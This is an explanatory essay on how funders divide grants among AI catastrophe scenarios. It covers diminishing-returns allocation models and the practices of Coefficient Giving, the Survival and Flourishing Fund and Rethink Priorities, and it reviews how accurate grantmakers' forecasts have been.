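Funders usually take the best opportunities in an area first, so each further dollar does less good than the last. A funder should therefore keep moving money to the area where the next dollar does the most good, until it does equal good in every area (Oehlsen 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*).

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of spending on a scenario brings the same benefit. Spending xᵢ on scenario i then brings a benefit of wᵢ ln xᵢ, and the next dollar adds wᵢ/xᵢ. The total benefit is highest when the next dollar adds the same amount in every scenario. This requires xᵢ to be proportional to wᵢ, so the foundation spends $5 million, $3 million and $2 million.

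If spending instead achieves wᵢxᵢᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the next dollar achieves a·wᵢxᵢᵃ⁻¹. Setting this equal across scenarios makes xᵢ proportional to wᵢ^(1/(1−a)). For square-root returns (a = 0.5) the exponent is 2, so the budget is split in proportion to the squared weights, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. With linear returns (a = 1) the next dollar achieves wᵢ however much the foundation has already spent, so all the money goes to the scenario with the highest wᵢ.

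| Returns | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Square root, x^0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| x^0.625 | 74.5% | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| x^0.9 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The curve depends on how scarce the best opportunities are. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the curve for opportunities that follow a power law. Returns are logarithmic if opportunities ten times as good are ten times as scarce, and follow a square root if they are a hundred times as scarce. The post reports that Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns by default, but has used the equivalent of x^0.625 for the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell.

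Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic in any field with many different problems. In one example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and half the money needed to solve them all would solve the easiest 85. As evidence, he notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown only steadily while research spending has grown exponentially. He expects higher returns at the start of a field, and cites a count of leading contributors in which growth was logarithmic in mature fields and square-root in new ones, though he doubts that such a count measures progress well. Work on AI catastrophes is fairly new, so a curve between the logarithmic and square-root ones seems a reasonable guess. It would give misalignment between 50% and 66% of the money.

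### Money that others already spend

These percentages apply to everyone's spending together, because earlier money has already used up the best opportunities. Suppose other funders spend $20 million on the three scenarios. With the foundation's $10 million, the total is $30 million. Under logarithmic returns the foundation should bring each scenario up to its part of that total:

| | Others' spending | Target for total | Foundation's grants |
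|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | $14 million | $15 million | $1 million |
| Misuse | $5 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Power concentration | $1 million | $6 million | $5 million |

The foundation's funding weights are therefore 10%, 40% and 50%, although the probability shares were 60%, 20% and 20%. If others had already spent more than the target on a scenario, the foundation would give it nothing and divide its money among the other scenarios by the same rule.

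Under logarithmic returns, dividing w by current spending shows which scenario is most neglected. The result is 3.6 for misalignment, 6 for misuse and 20 for power concentration, so the foundation's first dollar does almost six times as much good against power concentration as against misalignment. Oehlsen makes a similar comparison for lead poisoning. Philanthropists spend about 45 cents on it for each year of healthy life lost to it, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. As she notes, her comparison leaves out tractability, which w includes.

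The figures for other funders have to be forecasts of future spending, not just records of past spending. Those funders may also react to what the foundation does. If they withdraw a dollar from work on power concentration for every dollar the foundation puts in, the foundation in effect pays for whatever they do with the money they save.

### What wrong weights cost

Suppose the right weights are w but the foundation divides a budget X by some other weights q. (For simplicity, leave out other funders here.) Under logarithmic returns, it achieves Σ wᵢ ln(qᵢX) instead of Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢX). The difference is

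loss = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/qᵢ)

In money, this loss is the fraction c of a correctly divided budget that the foundation could lose and still do as well as with the incorrectly divided one. Losing a fraction c lowers the benefit by −ln(1 − c), and setting this equal to the loss gives c = 1 − e^(−loss).

If the right weights are 50%, 30% and 20% and the foundation splits its money equally, the loss is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.333) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.333) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.333) = 0.069

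which is equivalent to losing about 7% of the budget. If the right weights are 90%, 8% and 2%, the loss is 0.72, or about half the budget. An equal split costs more when returns diminish more slowly:

| Right weights | Logarithmic | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 7% | 12% | 33% |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 51% | 59% | 63% |

Modest errors in the shares do little harm because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. In the earlier example of partition dependence, the six-item list raised the share for misuse from 20% to 29%. If all the scenarios are equally severe and tractable, using the distorted shares costs only about 3% of the budget.

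Larger disagreements are much more expensive. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimates imply a misuse share of 50%, and the concerned group's imply 3%. If a funder follows the concerned group and the sceptics are right, it wastes about 65% of its budget. The opposite mistake wastes about 42%.

But these percentages are shares of very different total risks. The sceptics' figures add up to 0.06% and the concerned group's to 15.5%, so a mistake matters far more if the concerned group is right. A funder who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right and wants the greatest expected benefit should therefore average the camps' risk estimates before calculating shares. Misuse then gets 3.4%, compared with 27% if the funder averages the camps' shares.

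### When better estimates are worth buying

A better estimate is worth paying for only if it could change the budget. Suppose the foundation uses weights of 50%, 30% and 20% because it can't tell which of two equally likely cases is true. The right weights are 70%, 15% and 15% in the first case and 30%, 45% and 25% in the second. Under logarithmic returns, using the averaged weights has an expected cost equivalent to 8.3% of the budget, so the foundation should pay up to $830,000 to learn which case is true.

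No panel can promise that. If a study has a 75% chance of pointing to the right case, the foundation should move only part of the way, to 60%, 22.5% and 17.5% after one result or to 40%, 37.5% and 22.5% after the other. The study is then worth about $210,000. Its value roughly triples if it also guides the other funders' $20 million, which is a good reason to share the cost and publish the results. Under linear returns the study is worth nothing, because misalignment comes first and gets all the money after either result.

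A better estimate of the total risk would change little in one model of how AI companies use computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Extra safety work can take computing power from either of the other two uses. In the baseline version, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. But the company should also start taking it from capability research at the same point in both cases, so a better estimate of the total risk would not change which uses the computing power should come from.

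Gan also finds that fixing the split before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also makes AI more capable. Learning how often it makes AI more capable is therefore more useful than learning how well it works. These results depend on the scenario Gan assumes and are not estimates of the actual risk.

### Projects that reduce several risks

The foundation pays for projects, and one project can reduce several risks. The table takes up the example after the foundation has made its grants of $1 million, $4 million and $5 million, and shows how much of each scenario's risk one more grant of $1 million would remove:

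| Project | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.08% | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 0 | 0.24% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Legal limits on AI in security forces | 0 | 0 | 0.30% | 4.8 |
| Protecting AI models from theft | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 6.2 |

The score is the sum of each reduction multiplied by the scenario's share and severity. For protection from theft, this is 60 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 6.2. The first three projects have equal scores because the foundation has already divided its money so that the next dollar does equal good in each area.

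Protection from theft has the highest score, although it is not the best project for any single scenario. A foundation that first set a budget for each scenario and then picked the best project for each would never fund it. It is better to score whole projects and let the choice of projects determine how much is spent on each scenario. The scores should also include harm. If protecting the models mainly helped a few companies keep control of them and raised the risk of power concentration by 0.05%, the project's score would fall to 3.0, the lowest in the table.

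Adding up the benefits of separate projects works when the projects are small. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why it fails for the largest ones. They imagine two catastrophes, each of which will halve people's consumption unless they pay to avert it. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert one and 60%, not 80%, to avert both, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. If averting each catastrophe costs 35%, both projects look worthwhile separately, but the best choice is to avert only one. This matters to governments that might spend a large part of national income, but hardly to a foundation with $10 million.

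In that example, people would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one. The second catastrophe raises the figure to 40% because it makes people poorer, so they value what they have left more highly. A second extinction risk has the opposite effect, making it less valuable to remove the first. With two independent extinction risks of 50% each, humanity's chance of survival is 25%. Removing one risk raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 points, and removing the other as well adds another 50. Someone who thinks the total risk is very high therefore has an extra reason to favour projects that reduce several risks together. At the foundation's total of 5%, the effect is too small to matter.

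### Should a donor diversify?

If a donor wants the greatest expected benefit and believes one area is the best place for her first dollar, it is usually the best place for her second dollar too. Investors spread their money because losing half their savings would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. That reason doesn't apply to charity, because the last life a donor saves matters as much as the first.

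That changes only when her own giving uses up the best opportunities. In the example with $20 million from others, a donor with less than $2.3 million should give everything to work on power concentration. Above that amount she should also fund work on misuse, and she should fund work on misalignment only if she has more than $8 million. Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grantmaking institutions and not to typical individual donors. Diminishing returns are a good example of such a reason.

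Donors may also learn from their grants. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several reasons to support more than one charity, including new evidence that changes a donor's mind. A small grant in an unfamiliar area can show whether competent people are working there. But the chance to learn justifies a small grant only if the result could change a later one, and it can equally justify keeping some money back.

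Another reason is aversion to risk. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) imagines a donor with $200 and two charities. One does two units of good per $100 and the other does one, with even odds on which is which. Giving everything to one charity does either two or four units of good, while splitting the money evenly does three for certain. The average is three either way, so someone who cares only about the expected benefit has no preference.

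Buchak argues that it is also rational to care more about bad outcomes. Her method counts the guaranteed minimum in full and weights any improvement on it by less than the probability of that improvement. If the weight is the square of the probability, giving everything to one charity is worth 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5, and splitting is worth 3. She shows that dislike of unknown probabilities can also justify splitting, provided that the probabilities limit one another. Scenario shares meet this condition because they add up to 100%.

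Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, reply that this kind of argument works only for donors who dislike risk in the difference they make themselves. They argue that such donors are not purely trying to make the world better. In a version of one of their examples, the outcome of each choice depends on a coin toss:

| | World if heads | World if tails | Donor's difference |
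|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Option B | 10 | 25 | 0 or 25 |

B is clearly better for the world than A, because B has an equal chance of yielding 10 or 25, while A has an equal chance of yielding 10 or 20. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may still choose A.

Greaves and colleagues also describe two donors who each choose between saving two lives for certain, while causing a small harm, and a harmless gamble with even odds of saving four lives or none. If both gamble, exactly one succeeds, so they save four lives without causing harm. If both choose the certain option, they also save four lives but cause the harm twice. Funders can therefore do worse together when each tries to guarantee their own success.

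Buchak acknowledges that her conclusion depends on what else is happening in the world. If everyone else already gives to one charity, a donor who dislikes risk to the world should give everything to the other. This kind of risk aversion gives the foundation a reason to fund neglected scenarios, but not necessarily to spread its own grants. Snowden rejects risk aversion altogether in choices that affect other people.

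Donors may also be unsure about values. Someone who cares most about future generations may consider extinction far worse than a dictatorship, while someone more concerned with living people may not. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations in proportion to one's confidence in each moral theory, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. One can treat the theories as parties to a negotiation, each with a say over part of the money.

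One objection to proportional splitting is that it can miss a compromise that every theory ranks second, just as separate scenario budgets miss the project against theft. A donor could instead average the severities that the theories imply and use the result to calculate w. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* compares negotiation with an averaging method of this kind and does not settle which is better.

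For a foundation that adds $10 million to a field of $20 million, diminishing returns are enough to justify several grants. The other arguments are more controversial and would change this budget less.

### Recalculating the budget for each expert

Before making the grants, the foundation can check how much they depend on whose shares it uses. Take the three experts from the discussion of pooling, each of whom gave 60% or 70% to the danger they study. With the same severity, tractability and spending by others, logarithmic returns lead to these grants, in millions of dollars:

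| Shares used | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 3.80 | 4.15 | 2.05 |
| Biosecurity specialist | 0 | 8.09 | 1.91 |
| Historian of coups | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Average of the three | 0 | 4.60 | 5.40 |

Power concentration gets at least $1.9 million in every row, even though the alignment researcher considers it the least likely scenario. This is because other funders spend so little on it. If they in fact spend $5 million instead of $1 million, it gets nothing under the first two experts' shares. The foundation should therefore check how much other funders spend before it pays for another round of probability estimates.

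The average is a sensible basis for the rest of the budget. If one of the experts is right, using the average will have wasted the equivalent of $1.5 million to $2.5 million, depending on which expert it is. Following the wrong expert could waste almost $7 million.

The foundation can run the same check on single projects. These are the scores from the project table, recalculated with each expert's shares:

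| Project | Alignment researcher | Biosecurity specialist | Historian of coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 4.8 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Legal limits on AI in security forces | 2.4 | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| Protecting AI models from theft | 5.3 | 9.0 | 10.7 |

If the foundation requires a score of at least 5, protection from theft passes whichever of the three experts' shares it uses, while each of the other projects passes with only one expert's. The foundation can fund protection from theft without deciding which expert is right, as long as the estimates of what the project would achieve are accurate.

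## How funders set weights and how their own predictions turned out

Real funders of work on AI catastrophes use looser methods than the foundation's calculation, at least in their published accounts. They divide money among teams, grant evaluators or charitable funds. The people who choose the grants mostly leave their beliefs about scenarios unstated.

### Portfolios and thematic teams

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith wrote his six-step estimate, called its method worldview diversification. It set aside part of its capital for each of several worldviews (combinations of values and beliefs) that it found plausible. One gives great weight to future generations, another to people alive today and a third to farm animals. Grants competed mainly with others in the same portfolio, so a grant for malaria nets did not have to outscore one for AI research on a single scale.

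The plausibility of a worldview differs from the probability of an event, since someone can be sure how likely an AI catastrophe is and still not know how much future generations matter. Staff use a scenario's probability later, when they compare grants within the portfolio for the long-term future. Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%, is one such probability. It covered only one form of misalignment, so it didn't provide relative weights for different scenarios.

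The organisation has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how it now works. Most of its AI teams cover one theme each and hedge across possible arrival dates for AI that transforms society. Another team, launched in 2025, plans for such AI arriving within the next few years. The probabilities that visibly affect this structure are therefore about timing. The announcement gives no shares for misalignment, misuse or power concentration.

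It does give totals:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These figures cannot be converted into shares for each scenario, because fieldbuilding, which brings new people into the field, and better security at AI companies can help against any scenario. Biosecurity comes closest to a single scenario, and it received 15% of the two columns' total in 2024 and 16% in 2025. But it also covers natural pandemics, and spending depends on tractability as well as probability. If returns are logarithmic, nobody else spends anything, and the two catastrophes are equally severe and equally tractable to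 work on, the 2025 figures imply that a biological catastrophe is 19% as likely as an AI catastrophe. Under the same assumptions about returns, other spending and severity, that percentage falls to 6% if biosecurity is three times as tractable and rises to 56% if it is a third as tractable.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving is moving faster because it now expects powerful AI sooner than it did before. It also wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors, and organisations need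 time to hire and plan.

Because fewer people approve each grant, one grantmaker's view of the scenarios probably has more influence. The organisation says staff time is now the main limit on its giving, so a scenario's funding may depend partly on how many grantmakers work on it, whatever its probability share.

### The S-process

The "S" in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* stands for "simulation". In each round, four to twelve "recommenders" read the applications and use an app to work out grants with the funders, who make the final decisions.

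According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, recommenders state how much good the next dollar would do for each application at each level of funding. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funded the round, stated in a similar way how much he wanted to defer to each recommender.

In a simplified, invented case, one recommender has $600,000 to give. She values the first dollar for an alignment laboratory at 10 and the first dollar for a DNA-screening project at 5. For each, the value of an additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. She does best by giving $533,000 to the laboratory and $67,000 to the screening project, because the next dollar is then worth 4.7 in either place.

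That 10 partly reflects how likely she thinks misalignment is, but nobody can work out her probability from it. She could have reached it by thinking misalignment very likely and the laboratory ordinary, or misalignment unlikely and the laboratory excellent. The 2025 announcement gives no scenario probabilities. Tallinn influences the weight of each scenario by choosing recommenders and deciding how far to trust them. Nate Soares, one of the 12 recommenders in 2025, had put the probability of Carlsmith's scenario above 77%.

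The round recommended $34.33 million in grants, although the organisers had expected $10 million to $20 million. Six recommenders sat on a main track, three on a "freedom" track and three on a "fairness" track. The organisers also simulated an average recommender, who gave everyone's stated values equal influence. These are four of the results, in thousands of dollars:

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
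|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| PIBBSS (AI research that draws on biology and social science) | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 |
| FAR AI (AI safety research) | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |
| GovAI (AI policy research) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |

An applicant seems to need one enthusiastic track more than general approval. SecureDNA and PIBBSS each received over $1 million, mainly from a single track, and a median would have ignored that support. The simulated average gave them nothing and supplied most of the money for FAR AI and GovAI. Those two may be compromises that many recommenders liked but few ranked first, which separate budgets can miss. But a zero in the table does not necessarily mean a low opinion, because once one track has funded an organisation, all the recommenders may think the next dollar there would do less good.

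### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched the most explicit of these methods in May 2026. Its Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and passes them on to other funds. At launch there were eight, covering global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes, with one fund each for AI, biological risks and nuclear weapons.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the calculation:

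1. Researchers estimate how much good each fund does per dollar and how quickly this falls as the fund grows.
2. They define several worldviews, which differ on matters such as the importance of animals, the distant future and the avoidance of risk. Each worldview gets a weight.
3. They score every fund under every worldview.
4. A program hands out an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. Each step goes to the funds with the best scores, and their scores then fall.
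5. The program repeats this for six ways of combining the worldviews, and the researchers take a weighted average of the results.

Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* has to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, biological and nuclear causes in its first step, so that it can compare the three catastrophe funds. It warns that small changes in this division can shift significant parts of the allocation, so it expresses less confidence in the split among these three funds than in the rest.

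The square-root returns from the previous section show how this can happen. Suppose the three funds are equally good at reducing their own risks, and the shares are 80% for AI, 15% for biological and 5% for nuclear causes. The biological fund then gets 3.4% of the money for catastrophes. If 10 percentage points move from AI to biological causes, it gets 11.3%, more than three times as much.

At launch, the model also cut the estimated value of everything except AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI ends or transforms the world and makes other work pointless. A reader thought that 46% for animal welfare was still too much, given the pace of AI progress. Rethink Priorities answered that even a 90% cut would give the AI fund little more. The three catastrophe funds together would get less, because the cut also applies to biological and nuclear work. Rethink Priorities chose the 40%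 figure by informally asking several people and using its own judgement, and would like to replace this with a formal survey or a Delphi panel. The current method uses a separate multiplier for each fund instead of the single 40% cut.

Neither calculation requires shares for misalignment, misuse and power concentration, and the description of the method includes none. At launch, all the AI safety money went to a single fund run by Longview Philanthropy, so Longview's grantmakers decide how to divide it among scenarios. Power concentration may get some separate attention later, because the researchers are considering a fund to protect democracy.

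The sums are still small, with first payments totalling just over $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *cross cause fund our first distribution round*. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* cautions against treating the allocation as correct to the nearest percent, since many similar allocations would be just as defensible.

One reader objected that much of the research team had a background in animal welfare or catastrophic risk. The organisation denied that this was a good test of bias and asked critics to name specific assumptions that were wrong. Both have a point. A team's background can influence hundreds of small decisions, much as the mix of specialists can influence a panel's average. But critics can find the model's assumptions and change them, which they can't do with a recommender's 10 for an alignment laboratory. A public tool called Donor Compass lets donors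 run a version of the model with their own assumptions.

### When one funder dominates

In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much to its AI work as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all purposes. Their combined total was $385 million. Moving a tenth of that total from one scenario to another would take $38.5 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole round. The field's funding weights therefore depend heavily on what Coefficient Giving's staff believe.

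Critics of this concentration argue that many grantees could not replace their main funder if it withdrew, and that some plan their work around what its staff will think. If the staff share a blind spot, there is no other funder of similar size to correct it. A scandal or a loss of assets would also affect much of the field at once. The collapse of the FTX Foundation in 2022 did great damage, although the foundation supplied only a small part of the field's money.

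However, experienced grantmakers are scarce. New foundations might hire them away from existing ones, or hire people with the same opinions, which would add organisations but no new views. Two funders may also pay for the same work without knowing it.

The hardest trade-off concerns mistakes. Suppose each funder has a 40% chance of rejecting a good project and a 10% chance of accepting a harmful one, and that funders judge independently:

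| | One funder | Five funders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody funds the good project | 40% | 1% |
| Somebody funds the harmful project | 10% | 41% |

Having more funders is clearly better if bad projects only waste money, but it can be worse if a bad project could do harm, such as speeding up dangerous research. Funders who share their assessments can keep some of the benefit and avoid some of the harm. If all funders make the same mistakes, adding more of them brings little extra benefit or harm.

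The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to attract other donors through matching pledges. In 2025, $9.7 million of its recommended funding depended on grantees raising money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted such terms got a higher evaluation, because the fund's app counted the outside money as part of the benefit.

### How accurate grantmakers' forecasts have been

Some funders also forecast what their grants will achieve. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote into their grant proposals. Examples include a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

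By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and the staff had marked 743 as true or false. The mean Brier score was 0.217. In the decomposition given earlier, that is

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Of the 743 events, 382 (51%) happened, so the outcome variance is 0.250. Prieto gives the resolution as 0.037, and subtraction gives 0.004 for miscalibration. The staff were therefore well calibrated on the whole but not very good at telling which events would happen. The resolution would be 0.037 if half the forecasts concerned events that happened 69% of the time and the other half concerned events that happened 31% of the time.

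Luke Muehlhauser, who helped set up the forecasting, suggested that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution takes research. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. It is unclear whether spending more time would be worthwhile, since they have many other duties.

The worst results came from forecasts above 90%, where only slightly more than half of the events happened. There were eight of these forecasts, so presumably five came true. If each event had really had a 95% chance of happening, three or more of the eight would fail to happen about once in 170 tries. That is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, but it is weaker given that the chart has ten groups, any of which could have looked bad by chance.

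Other groups of forecasts showed the same pattern. Events given a probability of 10% or less happened 12% of the time, while the average forecast for them was 6%. After a reader noticed the pattern, Open Philanthropy fitted a line through all ten groups. When the stated probability rose by 10 points, the observed frequency rose by about 9 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to just under 10. On that line, events forecast at 90% happen roughly 85% of the time, and events forecast at 10% happen roughly 15% of the time.

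The real record may be worse. The person who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true, and could read an ambiguous result generously. Some forecasts were about the funder's own decisions, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. Of the forecasts that were ready to be scored, 45% had not been marked true or false, often because staff wait to score them until a grant comes up for renewal. Grants that are never renewed may have gone worse than the others.

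Prieto also found that long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, but staff chose their own questions and may have avoided distant events that seemed hard to predict. About half of the forecasts were for no more than two years ahead, and only 13% were for four years or more ahead.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a similar pattern in global health. Of the 660 forecasts its researchers made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had resolved. Events they considered unlikely happened somewhat more often than they had predicted, and likely events somewhat less often. Among forecasts between 10% and 20%, for instance, the average was 17%, but 25% of the events happened.

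The researchers and their grantees also underestimated how long work would take. In January 2022, GiveWell predicted with 60% confidence that by April 2023 it would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then, it did not yet have enough new data to make the estimate. Such delays could matter more for AI safety, because a project that finishes a year late may be useless if powerful AI has already arrived. GiveWell planned to train its researchers in forecasting and repeat the review every year.

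### Why a good grant record says little about scenarios

Suppose two grantmakers both fund an alignment laboratory, but one gives misalignment a weight of 60% and the other gives it 20%. If both forecast a 70% chance that the laboratory will hire two more researchers within a year, they will get the same Brier score whatever happens. Even a thousand matching forecasts of this kind would not show which grantmaker is right about misalignment.

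Forecasts of grantees' results also leave out most of what matters to a funder. A laboratory can hire researchers and publish papers as predicted without making any catastrophe less likely, and it might have done both without the grant. Open Philanthropy recognised this when it adopted forecasting. An internal document argued that staff may never learn whether a grant caused a success, but can at least check whether their predictions came true. That is a good reason to score predictions about grants, but the scores do not measure the grants' effect on the risk of catastrophe.

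Like other forecasting records, Open Philanthropy's is weak evidence of how well forecasters predict rare and distant events, because about half of the events in it happened, most of them within a few years.

The record does help with tractability, one part of the budget calculation. If a grantmaker gives a project a 90% chance of reaching its goal, and such projects succeed 60% of the time, she overstates its expected benefit by half. A funder could use its past results to correct such estimates, and would have far more data for this than for correcting any estimate of catastrophe.

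Funders could also record the weights they now leave unstated. For each grant, staff could divide 100 points among the scenarios the grant is meant to prevent. They could then weight the points by grant size and add them up over a year to show how the organisation's funding was actually divided among scenarios. Staff who are surprised by the result could ask whether they intended that division.

### Equal splits in budgets

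People tend to divide money evenly among the options they see, as they do with probability. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler showed this for American retirement plans. Some employees spread their savings evenly over the funds on offer, so the amount they invested in shares depended on how many of the funds held shares. An even split puts 80% into shares when a plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20% when it offers one share fund and four bond funds.

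Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way people group the options also affects how they divide money. Small changes in presentation altered how much participants gave to each beneficiary. The effect was weaker in people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences.

David Bardolet, Craig Fox and Dan Lovallo found a similar tendency in companies, whose capital budgets leaned towards equal amounts for each business unit. In their experiments, managers also changed their allocations when the same company was divided into units differently.

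None of this evidence comes from AI philanthropy, so applying it there is an inference. Grantmakers have experience and strong views, which should weaken the effect. But they have no profits or death rates from which to learn that a split is wrong.

If grantmakers show this effect, its size would depend on whether they think in scenarios or in projects. Suppose the foundation has four good projects against misalignment, two against misuse and one against power concentration. An equal split over the three scenarios gives misalignment 33%, while an equal split over the seven projects gives it 57%. If the equal split has a weight of 30% in the final decision, as in the earlier example, switching from scenarios to projects raises misalignment's share by 7 percentage points, or about $700,000 of the $10 million. Adding a thematic team could have a similar effect on a large funder's budget.

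For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $10 million to $20 million through its main track. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million through each of two special tracks and three themed rounds, on subjects from climate change to human self-enhancement. These five are unlikely to deserve exactly the same amount, but equal amounts can be a sensible starting point when nobody yet knows what the applications will be like, and the final grants need not follow the plan. In 2025 the fund had also expected to give $2 million to $4 million through each of the two special tracks, but the freedom track's recommenders recommended $14 million and the fairness track's recommended $1.8 million.

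A funder can test whether grouping projects by scenario affects its budget by having two teams of staff divide the same sum independently. One team divides it among scenarios and then among the projects within each, while the other divides it directly among projects. If the teams' totals for each scenario differ by more than colleagues usually disagree, the grouping is influencing the budget.
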